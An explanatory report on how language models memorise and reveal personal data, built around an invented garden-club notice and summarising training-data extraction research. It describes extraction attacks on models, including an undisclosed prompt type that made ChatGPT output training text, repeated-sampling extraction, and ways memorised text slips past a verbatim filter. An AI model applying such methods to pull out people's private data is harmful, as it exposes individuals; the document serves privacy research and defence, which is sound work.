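# How language models disclose memorised personal data, word for word and in paraphrase

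## How personal data enters a language model and comes out again

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, most of which they copy from the public web. This writing includes people's names, addresses and phone numbers, as well as accounts of what they did and what happened to them. Some of this information comes out again when someone uses the finished model, either in the original words or reworded so thoroughly that no phrase matches the page it came from.

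The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". This definition covers both a phone number and a sentence about its owner's health. Much of the technical research instead uses the term personally identifiable information (PII), and often measures only strings with a fixed format, such as email addresses.

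Take an invented case. A garden club in a small town posts this on its website:

> The Pell Harbor Garden Club will not meet in March. Our secretary, Ilse Varnham of Pell Harbor, has begun treatment for multiple sclerosis. To send a card or offer her a lift to the clinic, call 802-555-0142.

Neither Varnham nor the town exists, and the number comes from a block that phone companies reserve for fiction. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, picks up the notice, which ends up in a training corpus.

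### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. This vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 200,000 entries (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). A list of whole words could never be complete, because people keep coining names and technical terms (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*), so models use smaller pieces, which can combine into words that were not in the training data. For example, "Edward" may split into "ed" and "ward", which also appear in "edit" and "forward" (Yeong, *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models*).

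Models also split numbers into tokens, though not all in the same way. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, report that the Qwen models and early versions of Llama give every digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models have tokens for groups of up to three digits. Varnham's number, including its two hyphens, becomes twelve tokens under the first scheme and six under the second (802, 555, 014, 2 and the hyphens).

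The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The word "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A separate procedure called decoding then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

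Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt to the same model always gives the same text. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) pictures a stick cut into pieces, one for each token and as long as the token is probable. Sampling throws a dart at the stick, and greedy decoding takes the longest piece without throwing. Most chatbots sample, with a setting called temperature that stretches or evens out the pieces beforehand. If $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$ the temperature, the probability becomes

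$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. High temperatures push the probabilities of all four words towards 0.25. At any temperature above zero, every token can still be selected.

The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. Suppose a model that works digit by digit has reached "call 802-555-", and at each of the last four places it gives the correct digit a probability of 0.4, more than any other. Greedy decoding then prints Varnham's number every time, while sampling at temperature 1 prints it with probability 0.4⁴, or about once in forty tries. If a wrong digit becomes slightly more likely than the correct one at the last place, greedy decoding never prints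 the right number, but sampling still prints it about as often as before. A model with no information about those four digits would still produce them once in 10,000 tries. A claim that a model "gives out" a number is therefore incomplete unless it includes how the tester drew text from the model and how many times.

### From web pages to a chatbot

The probabilities come from the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of real text and computes probabilities for the next token. The training program then calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. For example, if the text so far ends in "call 802-555-01" and the next digit is 4, the loss is about 2.3 if the model gave 4 a probability of 0.1, and about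 0.1 if it gave 4 a probability of 0.9. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. At every position the model receives the true preceding text rather than its own guesses, so a training step on the notice has the same form as a later request in which a user types the notice's opening words.

Training leaves behind changed weights. Yeong, who heads the Singapore Academy of Law, contrasts this with a spreadsheet, where a customer's name and address sit together in a row that a query can fetch. In a language model, the only readable text is the vocabulary list, which does not record which pieces belong together. This describes the files accurately, but the model can still produce a ten-digit number without storing it in a row, if its weights make the right digits probable after the right words. Whether the law should then treat the model as holding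 personal data is disputed. Researchers define memorisation by what the model outputs. In their survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write that it occurs when a model "can reproduce specific training sequences" if given suitable context.

Most pretraining text comes originally from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts its collection at more than 300 billion pages, growing by 3 to 5 billion a month. The collection excludes pages that require a login, including much of social media, but it can include a garden club's public notice board. According to Barolo, Common Crawl makes up 85.3% of Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens. The Pile, an older open corpus of 825 gigabytes, combines web pages with books, research papers, Wikipedia and other material, such as the internal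 emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Makers of commercial models usually publish only a few general facts about their data, so nearly all counts by outsiders come from open corpora.

Data collection stops before a model's release, at a date called the knowledge cutoff. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a cutoff at the end of September 2024. If the club had posted its notice between those dates, GPT-5's pretraining data could not have contained it.

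A model fresh from pretraining does little except continue text. If asked who the secretary of the Pell Harbor Garden Club is, it might well continue with a second question. Two further stages turn it into a chatbot. In instruction tuning, developers train it on examples of requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people usually mark which of two replies is better, and further training makes replies of the preferred kind more likely. Developers can use this stage to teach a model to decline some requests, such as those for a private person's number. Both stages adjust the weights from pretraining, so a refusal is weak evidence that the number is no longer stored in them. Later training can also add personal data. Jurafsky and Martin single out models trained on electronic health records as an especially serious case.

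### What personal data web corpora hold

The most careful count of personal information in the Pile is in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026). They wrote search patterns for email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) and US and Canadian phone numbers, and added rules to exclude lookalikes such as book numbers and the placeholder 123-456-7890. They ran these detectors over the whole corpus, checked a sample of the hits by hand, and multiplied the totals by the share that were genuine.

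| Kind of identifier in the Pile | Strings flagged | Estimated genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.28 million | 0.28 million |
| The same, written with the +1 country code | 0.17 million | 0.03 million |

Fewer than a quarter of the flagged phone numbers were real. Other ten-digit numbers can look like phone numbers. For example, 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, begins with 214, a Dallas area code. Three years earlier, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, had estimated that the same corpus contained 38 million phone numbers, more than a hundred times the newer figure. They had checked 100 hits and judged 65% of them correct. Subramani and colleagues rechecked the older detectors on a larger sample, spread across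 the corpus's different kinds of source, and found almost no genuine numbers, so the newer figure is more trustworthy. It is still not a full count, because Subramani and colleagues measured how many of their hits were false but not how many real numbers they missed, and they did not look for numbers from outside North America.

Email addresses are easier to recognise, and the two studies' counts of them differ by less than a factor of two. Elazar and colleagues estimated that there are 7.6 million addresses in C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl, 35.2 million in RedPajama and 201 million in the English part of mC4. In each of these corpora, at least nine in ten of their email matches were correct. They also found a set of pages in C4 from a reverse phone lookup site, all built on one template, each with a different phone number. C4's makers had removed exact duplicates, but that kind of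 filter does not catch pages that differ only in the number.

All these figures concern strings with a recognisable format, such as the phone number 802-555-0142, which a search pattern can find. There is no such pattern for statements like "has begun treatment for multiple sclerosis", so the best evidence about them comes from people who looked at the data.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images gathered from links in Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022. They downloaded a random 0.1% of the set, extracted the text inside the images, used software to flag likely personal information and then inspected the flagged items by hand. They found credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates.

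The team investigated CVs in the most depth. A keyword search returned 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 were legible and not plainly fake. For 168 of these, they found a real person online, usually on LinkedIn, who matched the CV on at least three details, such as job title, city or graduation year. Scaling up from these matches gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such CVs in the full set. Many showed a phone number or an address, and some gave a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. In the captions, the team found 142 cases of a full name alongside the person's religion, race or sexual orientation. One caption named an unconscious child in a hospital bed and stated the child's condition.

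CommonPool is used to train image models, and its scanned passports would not be in the training data of a text-only language model. The audit is therefore indirect evidence about text corpora, although CommonPool draws on the same crawl and its captions are ordinary web text. The audit also suggests that taking down a page does not remove its text from a dataset. By April 2025, more than a fifth of the image links no longer worked, but the captions were still in the dataset. If the garden club deletes its notice in April, the existing copies will remain.

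### Identifiers and statements

The notice about Varnham contains several statements about her and an identifier, which is a string that points to one person or account. An identifier has to be exact to be useful. If one digit of her phone number is wrong, the call reaches a stranger or nobody. But the statement about her illness can be reworded in almost any way and still disclose it. An employer or insurer would learn as much from "Ilse Varnham, who helps run a garden club in Pell Harbor, has MS" as from the original. Even if her name is left out, anyone who can look up the club can identify her from "the secretary of the Pell Harbor Garden Club has MS".

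Measures of textual similarity can therefore mislead. To score a model's output, Subramani and colleagues count the single-character edits needed to turn it into the true string, divide by that string's length, and subtract the result from one. Varnham's number with a wrong last digit needs one edit in twelve characters, so it scores 0.92 out of 1, though nobody could reach her with it. The sentence about MS would score far lower against the notice, yet it fully discloses her illness. Subramani and colleagues apply the score only to identifiers, where a 1 does mean that the model produced the real string.

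The line between identifiers and statements is slightly blurred. Part of an identifier can work as a statement. An area code suggests where someone lives, and an email address ending in .nl points to the Netherlands. A small change can also make a statement false, for instance if the rewording attributes Varnham's illness to the club's treasurer.

### Four ways to arrive at a phone number

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for Varnham's number and it replies with ten digits. The model may have recalled the number, because training on the notice left weights that make those digits probable after her name. The chatbot may have retrieved it by searching the web while answering, finding the notice and copying the number. The model may have guessed correctly from clues. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) points out that Enron's email addresses followed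 the pattern of first name, dot, last name, so a model can work out an employee's address from the name alone. Or the model may have invented a string with the right format and no basis in fact. According to *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a model almost always supplies an email address when a sentence calls for one, whether or not the address exists.

Nobody can tell from the ten digits on the screen which of these happened. Finding out takes purpose-built tests. Varnham's case also raises other questions. How often do models repeat real names, addresses and numbers exactly, and what makes this more likely? How much personal data do they paraphrase or summarise, and when does that count as disclosure? How does a model come to connect a person with an illness independently of the sentence that reported it? Does repeating the notice wrong Varnham, given that the club had published it itself?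 Does a model that can repeat the notice legally contain her personal data? What safeguard would catch her diagnosis, which a filter for phone numbers would miss?

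## Word-for-word recall of names, addresses and numbers

Verbatim recall is output that exactly matches a stretch of the training text. Only matches above a minimum length count, because unrelated texts can share short runs of words by chance. Many researchers require 50 tokens. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues chose this length in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) after comparing news articles with datasets compiled before the articles appeared. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that figure to be safe.

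Varnham's phone number is only six to twelve tokens long, so if a model printed it inside a new sentence, it would not count as memorised under a rule that requires a 50-token match. Researchers who study identifiers look for the exact string instead, however short it is.

### Testing with and without the training text

Someone without a copy of the training text can give a model almost any prompt, collect a large amount of output and search it for memorised passages. *On the Privacy of LLMs* reports a test in which researchers gave a blank email header 5,000 times to GPT-J-6B, an open model with about six billion parameters. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron emails in the model's training data. Nasr and colleagues call a training passage extractable if a person without access to the training data can construct a prompt that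 makes the model produce it. A search of this kind gives a minimum count of extractable passages, since nobody can try every prompt.

A tester who has the training text can check whether the model will reproduce a chosen passage. They split the passage into a prefix and a suffix, give the model the prefix, let it continue by greedy decoding, and count a success if the continuation matches the suffix exactly. For the garden club's notice, the prefix would run from "The Pell Harbor Garden Club" to "call", and the suffix would be the phone number. Researchers call this discoverable extraction. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), it is the standard measure in research and in the reports released with new frontier models.

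Hardly anyone could supply that prefix without having the notice, which already contains the number, so the prefix test mainly measures what the weights retain. The blank-header experiment comes closer to measuring what a stranger could learn from the model.

### Counting repeated tries

Greedy decoding gives one continuation per prompt, so the prefix test gives only a yes or no result. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show how this can mislead. They tested Pythia, a family of open research models all trained on the Pile. In one example, the 12-billion-parameter model ranked the correct token first for each of the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix, but second for the 37th. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the original text, so the test recorded a failure. With the correct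 37th token, greedy decoding would have completed the passage. When Hayes and colleagues sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

Their alternative measure takes repeated tries into account. Let $q$ be the probability that a single sample reproduces the item. One sample misses it with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. The probability that the item appears at least once is therefore

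$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If each sample has a probability $q = 0.001$ of reproducing an item, the chance that $n = 1{,}000$ samples all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that it appears at least once is about 63%. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 700 samples, and reaching 99% takes about 4,600. Hayes and colleagues call an item $(n, p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ samples produce it with a probability of at least $p$. They calculate $q$ without drawing thousands of samples, by feeding the true text through the model once and multiplying the probabilities it gives each correct token.

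Suppose again that a model gives each of the last four digits of Varnham's number a probability of 0.4. Then $q$ is about 0.026, and 27 tries give an even chance of seeing the number. Anyone who obtained the number this way could call it to confirm that it was his.

Hayes and colleagues compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling on 10,000 excerpts from the Enron emails, using 50 tokens as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model completed 1.3% of the excerpts greedily, but 9.04% were extractable with enough samples. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. The greedy rate can also overstate what an ordinary user would see. When an excerpt counted only if it had at least an even chance of appearing within a set number of tries, the 2.8-billion-parameter model needed more than 17 tries per excerpt to match its greedy rate.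 The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower rate under repeated sampling.

With enough tries, a model might produce a passage by luck. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 emails from a spam collection that the model had not seen in training. They counted text as extractable if the model had at least a 90% chance of producing it within 500,000 tries. Only 0.3% of the unseen emails were extractable, compared with 4.4% of the Enron excerpts, so luck explains little of the result for 50-token passages.

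Phone numbers need more caution because a model can guess them by chance. If the first six digits are obvious from the context and the model has no information about the last four, $q$ is 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand samples then have the same 63% chance of including the right number. A hit after that many tries is weak evidence of memorisation unless the tester also runs the test on comparable numbers that were never in the training data.

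### History: planted secrets, GPT-2 and ChatGPT

The first systematic tests used invented secrets. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added a sentence with a random nine-digit number to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on the result. They then ranked the planted number, which they called a canary, among all one billion possible numbers according to the probability the model gave each. Their measure, exposure, is

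$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possibilities}) - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

The planted number, or canary, ranked first out of a billion, which gave it the maximum exposure of about 30. Greedy decoding from the start of the number would still have missed it, because the model's most probable first digit was 0 and the number began with 2.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for real secrets by training small models on the emails of individual Enron employees who had sent credit card or social security numbers. They extracted three of the ten numbers they looked for. They found much less memorisation in Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on billions of word sequences. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times became only about 1,000 times as probable as a random phrase, too little for their method to extract it. Researchers still use exposure.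 *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) plants codes in training samples and compares their likelihoods with those of other codes, which can reveal slight memorisation even when the generated text shows none.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, searched for memorised text in GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on web pages. They generated 600,000 samples, some from an empty prompt and others from short snippets of web text. To find likely copies of training data, they mainly looked for samples to which GPT-2 assigned a surprisingly high probability by comparison with a smaller model or a file-compression program. They inspected 1,800 candidates by hand, and OpenAI helped check them against the training data.

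Carlini and colleagues identified 604 memorised passages. Of these, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals and half for businesses. One in three of the samples they inspected was memorised, but this is not the rate at which GPT-2 copied its training data, because they selected the most suspicious samples. The figure of 604 is a minimum count, since they inspected so few of the samples.

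Nasr and colleagues extended the search to a commercial chatbot, the version of ChatGPT called gpt-3.5-turbo. They found a type of prompt that made it stop replying conversationally and sometimes output training text. With $200 worth of queries, they collected more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, which they confirmed by matching the output against nine terabytes of public web text. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9% contained some that appeared in the same web text.

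This last figure comes from an attack, not ordinary use. With a simpler prompting method, only 0.02% of the chatbot's output tokens were part of a copied 50-token passage. The team reported the flaw to OpenAI before publishing, and the attack did not work on any other production model they tested.

### Email addresses and phone numbers in Pythia

The most detailed recent count of memorised identifiers comes from Subramani and colleagues. They searched the Pile and confirmed by hand that 483 strings were genuine email addresses, IP addresses or phone numbers. They then gave six Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text before each string and had them continue it by greedy decoding. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the strings exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%.

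| Parameters | Email addresses (214) | IP addresses (127) | Phone numbers (61) | Phone numbers with +1 (81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 410 million | 8.4% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 16.4% | 11.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

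The largest model reproduced two of the 61 phone numbers in one column and four of the 81 in the other. One more hit would raise either rate by more than a percentage point, so these results are too few to tell whether larger models recall phone numbers better. The models did reproduce email addresses far more often than phone numbers. A plausible explanation is that an email address often contains the name of a person or organisation, which the preceding text may already have given, while the surrounding text gives no clue to the last digits of a phone number. The overall figure of 13.6% depends on the mix of identifiers in the sample, which Subramani and colleagues deliberately spread across types of identifier and kinds of source. That figure therefore does not estimate the share of all identifiers in the Pile that the model would reproduce.

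They also used their edit-based score for near misses, with an exact match scoring 1. When the output was longer than the true string, they scored the best-matching stretch of the true string's length. The average score for email addresses was above 0.3 at every model size. However, a middling score doesn't necessarily show much recall. If a model gets the area code and both hyphens of Varnham's number right and the other seven digits wrong, five of the twelve characters match and the score is 0.42.

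The largest model reproduced the area code for 20% of the phone numbers without a country code, six times as often as the full number. It also reproduced the username for 26% of the email addresses and the domain, the part after the @ sign, for 31%. Any of these parts can disclose something even when the rest of the string is wrong. A username often includes a surname, for example, and a domain can reveal an employer. But a model may work out an area code from a town mentioned in the prefix, so a correct part is weaker evidence of memorisation than a correct full number.

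### Size, repetition and prefix length

Larger models recall more text exactly. In the Enron tests by Hayes and colleagues, the greedy rate rose from 0.76% for the Pythia model with one billion parameters to 3.07% for the one with 12 billion. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) examines passages for which Pythia models, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. Most of these passages had at least six copies in the training data. A smaller group had fewer copies and followed none of the simple patterns the team checked for. This group made up 4.5% of the memorised passages in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, and 11.3% in the one with 12 billion. Personal details that appear on only a few pages would mostly fall into this group, so larger models may pose a greater risk to people who are rarely mentioned online.

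The type of model matters too. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a standard model with a diffusion model, which starts from blanks and fills them in over several rounds. Both had 1.1 billion parameters and the same initial training, followed by one pass through the Enron emails. The researchers tested both on 3,000 passages containing email addresses and 3,000 containing phone numbers, giving the models the 100 tokens before each identifier. They excluded email prompts containing another address, which might have revealed the domain.

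An item counted if the model had at least an even chance of producing it in 10,000 tries. By this test, the standard model could reproduce 213 email addresses and five phone numbers. The diffusion model could reproduce 16 email addresses and no phone numbers, even when it filled in one token at a time. Five phone numbers is very few for such a lenient test, which a model could pass by getting the first six digits right and guessing the last four at random. A diffusion model with eight billion parameters reproduced 179 email addresses and 23 phone numbers, but it had also seen about 150 times as much text in its earlier training.

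Language models are much more likely to reproduce a string that appears many times in their training data. Carlini and colleagues found a web page in GPT-2's training data that listed the same Reddit links many times. They sampled 10,000 continuations from the start of a link. The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced every link they tested that occurred at least 33 times on the page, and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest model produced none of the links. Hayes and colleagues found that extraction rates for phone numbers repeated within the Pile also rose with the number of copies.

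Some memorised text seems to come from a single source. GPT-2 reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in just one training document. But one document can repeat a name many times, and GPT-2's developers trained it on the whole dataset about 12 times.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested single exposure more directly in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They took partly trained Pythia models and continued training them on the original data, the Pile, with new passages inserted. The passages came from web content published after the Pile's cutoff date, so the models could not have seen them already. After one exposure, the model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce, on average, at most about 12 consecutive tokens of an ordinary passage, and about five if the passage's tokens were in random order. The result for ordinary passages came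 from training steps with 128 examples each. Recall fell as this number grew, and Pythia's original training used 1,024.

Huang and colleagues also examined passages that the same model reproduced even though an exact search found them to be rare in the training data. More than half were templates whose variable part usually appeared in the prompt. Another fifth had copies with different spacing, punctuation or wording, which the search had missed. The rest followed regular patterns or combined common ones. They conclude that verbatim memorisation after a single exposure is probably an illusion.

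A phone number is more like the shuffled passages than like ordinary prose. If the garden club's notice appeared on one page and a model of Pythia's size was trained on that page once, the model would probably not reproduce the number under greedy decoding. The risk would be higher if several directories copied the notice. The experiment does not show whether the same holds for today's largest models, which have far more than 6.9 billion parameters, or when someone samples thousands of times.

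Models also seem to get better at memorising as training progresses. When Huang and colleagues inserted the same passages at different stages of training, the later versions of a model memorised longer stretches. Subramani and colleagues found little change in their average score for identifiers between the halfway point of Pythia's training, at 70,000 steps, and the end, although their abstract describes a positive correlation between the amount of training and memorisation. The two results are compatible, because Huang and colleagues compared much earlier stages, starting after 1,000 steps.

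A longer or better prefix usually brings out more memorised text. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2 continued pi correctly for 25 digits from the prompt "3.14159", and for 799 digits when Carlini and colleagues added "pi is" in front. They had also found 273 memorised passages by prompting with short snippets of web text. Reusing the same snippets reproduced none of these passages reliably, but supplying everything that came before the memorised part reproduced nearly all of them. For identifiers in the Pile, Subramani and colleagues also found that scores rose with the length of the prefix, though the largest model still averaged 0.34 with only 10 tokens.

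Longer prompts had a more mixed effect in one recent experiment. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, fine-tuned small GPT-2-type models on medical sentences in four languages and counted the exact or nearly exact passages they could extract. For Italian, raising the prompt from five words to 25 increased the count from about 8,000 to more than 13,000. For English, the count levelled off early and then fell. Mishra and colleagues attribute such differences to the structure of the languages, but they started from a different model for each language, so the models may be responsible.

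### What an exact-match test cannot see

Training a model to chat can make the prefix test miss memorised text. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, though it had already produced every one in response to other prompts. A related OpenAI model without the conversational training completed 75%.

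A model can also produce an exact match without having memorised the text. Prashanth and colleagues point out that a model can perfectly continue a repeating or steadily rising sequence even if that sequence never appeared in its training data. Critics similarly argue that cues in the prompt explain many apparent cases of memorised personal data.

The test has a more basic limit for statements about people, because a model can disclose the same fact in different words. Suppose a model receives the first sentence of the garden club's notice and continues: "Ilse Varnham, the club's secretary, is being treated for MS." An exact-match test finds a mismatch at the first word, because the original continues with "Our". Hayes and colleagues describe a version of their measure that also accepts outputs within a set distance of the original. This would catch a phone number with different punctuation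 or a passage with a few changed words. But a distance large enough to accept the sentence about Varnham would also accept many sentences that have nothing to do with her.

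## Paraphrase and reuse of ideas as disclosure

A model can restate a training text in two ways. Paraphrase reuse rewords or reorders a sentence. Idea reuse condenses the main content of a longer passage into fewer sentences, or expands it into more. In *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, Lee, Le and colleagues (2023) applied these categories from plagiarism research to language models. They count swapped synonyms, rearranged words, and translation into another language and back as paraphrase.

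A paraphrase of the second sentence of the garden club's notice might read:

> Pell Harbor's Ilse Varnham, who is the garden club's secretary, has started having treatment for MS.

A summary of the whole notice, which is idea reuse, might read:

> The Pell Harbor Garden Club has called off its March meeting and is collecting cards for its secretary, who has MS.

| What a reader learns about Varnham | Exact copy | Paraphrase | Summary |
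|---|---|---|---|
| Her name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Her home town | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Her role in the club | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her diagnosis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| That her treatment has just begun | Yes | Yes | No |
| Her phone number | Yes | No | No |

The paraphrase keeps all the information in the sentence it restates. The summary leaves out the woman's name and number but keeps her diagnosis, because the diagnosis is the main news in the notice.

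When a model rewords a text, it can also add details that aren't in the original. In a summary, it might say that the club called off its meeting because its secretary has MS, a connection that isn't in the notice. An expanded version leaves more room for such additions, since the model has to fill the extra sentences. A reader could not tell an invented detail about Varnham from a real one.

### Hard cases

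A single output can contain both paraphrase and verbatim recall. Suppose a model writes, "If you can drive Ilse Varnham to her appointments, ring 802-555-0142." The sentence is a paraphrase, but the phone number is recalled verbatim.

Models can also disclose memorised identifiers when the prompt is a translation of the training text. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, collected English web passages from the Pile, each followed by an email address, a Twitter handle or a phone number. They translated the passages into Italian, Spanish, French and German and prompted seven models, from GPT-Neo to Qwen 2.5, with the translations. The models still produced some of the exact identifiers. A web search for a sample of the translations suggested that they had never been online, so the models had probably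 not seen them in training.

Recovery fell sharply when the team paraphrased the passages, even in English. The paraphrases changed the sentence structure and the order in which people and things appeared, while the translations had kept the original structure. Recovering an exact identifier therefore seems to depend less on the prompt's language than on how closely the prompt follows the original. Some email addresses may also have been guessable from names in the passage, which a translation leaves in place.

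The summary of the notice discloses a diagnosis without the person's name, but it is still personal data because the club has only one secretary. Whether a vaguer description identifies someone depends on how many people it fits. "A committee member of the Pell Harbor Garden Club" might fit six people, and a neighbour who has seen Varnham at the clinic could work out which one it is, while "a woman in New England" fits millions.

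At the other extreme, a model might write, "Garden clubs often rally round when a member falls ill." The model might never have written this without training on the notice, and the sentence arguably reuses the notice's idea. But it reveals nothing about Varnham, so the model has reused the idea without disclosing personal data.

*MosaicLeaks* (2026), a study of AI research assistants that can leak private documents through their web searches, makes a similar distinction. It uses a language model to judge whether an adversary's claims reveal private information. The judge's instructions exclude generic plausible statements, but a claim can count as a leak even if it omits or blurs some details. They also include a middle category for a sensitive name or figure that appears with enough context to be worrying but isn't clearly connected to that context.

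### Adding up the wordings

Since many sentences can convey the same fact, the probability of disclosing it is a sum. Let $W$ be the set of all outputs that convey the fact, and $P(w)$ the probability that a single sample is the output $w$. Then

$$P(\text{fact}) = \sum_{w \in W} P(w)$$

Suppose someone asks a model for news of the garden club. The model produces the notice's exact sentence about Varnham's illness with a probability of 0.0001, and each of 200 other wordings of the same fact with a probability of 0.0005. Together, these wordings have a probability of 0.1001. In ten samples, the exact sentence appears at least once with a probability of $1-0.9999^{10}$, or about 0.1%, while the fact appears at least once in some wording with a probability of $1-0.8999^{10}$, or about 65%. It takes seven samples to have at least an even chance of seeing the fact, and about 6,900 for the exact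 sentence.

If the model could never produce the original sentence, the chance of disclosure in ten samples would fall only from 65.2% to 65.1%. These numbers are invented. The chance of disclosure in any wording can be much closer to the chance of producing the original sentence, because the original wording may account for most of the probability when a model has memorised a passage strongly.

Rewording adds less to the chance of disclosing a phone number, because every output that discloses it must contain the right digits. Suppose the model writes a sentence offering Varnham's number in 10% of samples and, as in the earlier example, gets the digits right in about 2.6% of those. Each sample then has about a 0.26% chance of containing the correct number, however many ways the model can word the sentence around it.

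In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of sum for near-copies. They add up the probabilities of all continuations within a fixed number of token edits of the original. For one 50-token passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 model with 13 billion parameters had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text and at least a 71.6% chance of producing a version within five edits of it.

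They also tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on passages from throughout the novel. For 1,606 passages, the chance of extraction reached their threshold of one in a thousand only when they counted near-copies. For 1,289 of these, the model could not have produced the exact text under their sampling settings, which allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. The near-copies often differed from the original by as little as a space beside a dash.

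On Wikipedia text, counting near-copies raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57% for OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. The rate stayed near zero for articles written after the model's training data ended, so chance explains little of the increase.

This method can't be extended to free paraphrase. Replacing two tokens in a 50-token passage allows more than a trillion variants, so Cooper and colleagues search only the most probable ones. Nobody can list every sentence that would disclose Varnham's illness. Researchers have to collect outputs and decide whether each one conveys the fact, and their results depend on how they decide.

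### What a filter for exact copies lets through

A filter that blocks exact copies blocks only the original wording, so paraphrases can still get through. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built such a filter to see what the model would still output. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens from the training data. If it would, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

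The check has to be fast, so they stored the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored run but occasionally flags one that isn't there. The filter for the Pile took up only 1.6 gigabytes because they included only runs that occurred at least ten times, reasoning that models mostly memorise repeated text. If the garden club's notice had appeared on a single page, this filter would have let it through word for word.

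They tested the filter on GPT-Neo models and a related model with six billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They ran the prefix test with 50-token prefixes and greedy decoding. The filter made most memorised continuations much less similar to the original. But in some cases, the model changed about one token in ten and otherwise reproduced the memorised text. Many of these outputs were lists of numbers. Memorised text also got past the filter with spelling mistakes, different punctuation or spacing, and small substitutions such as "&" for "and".

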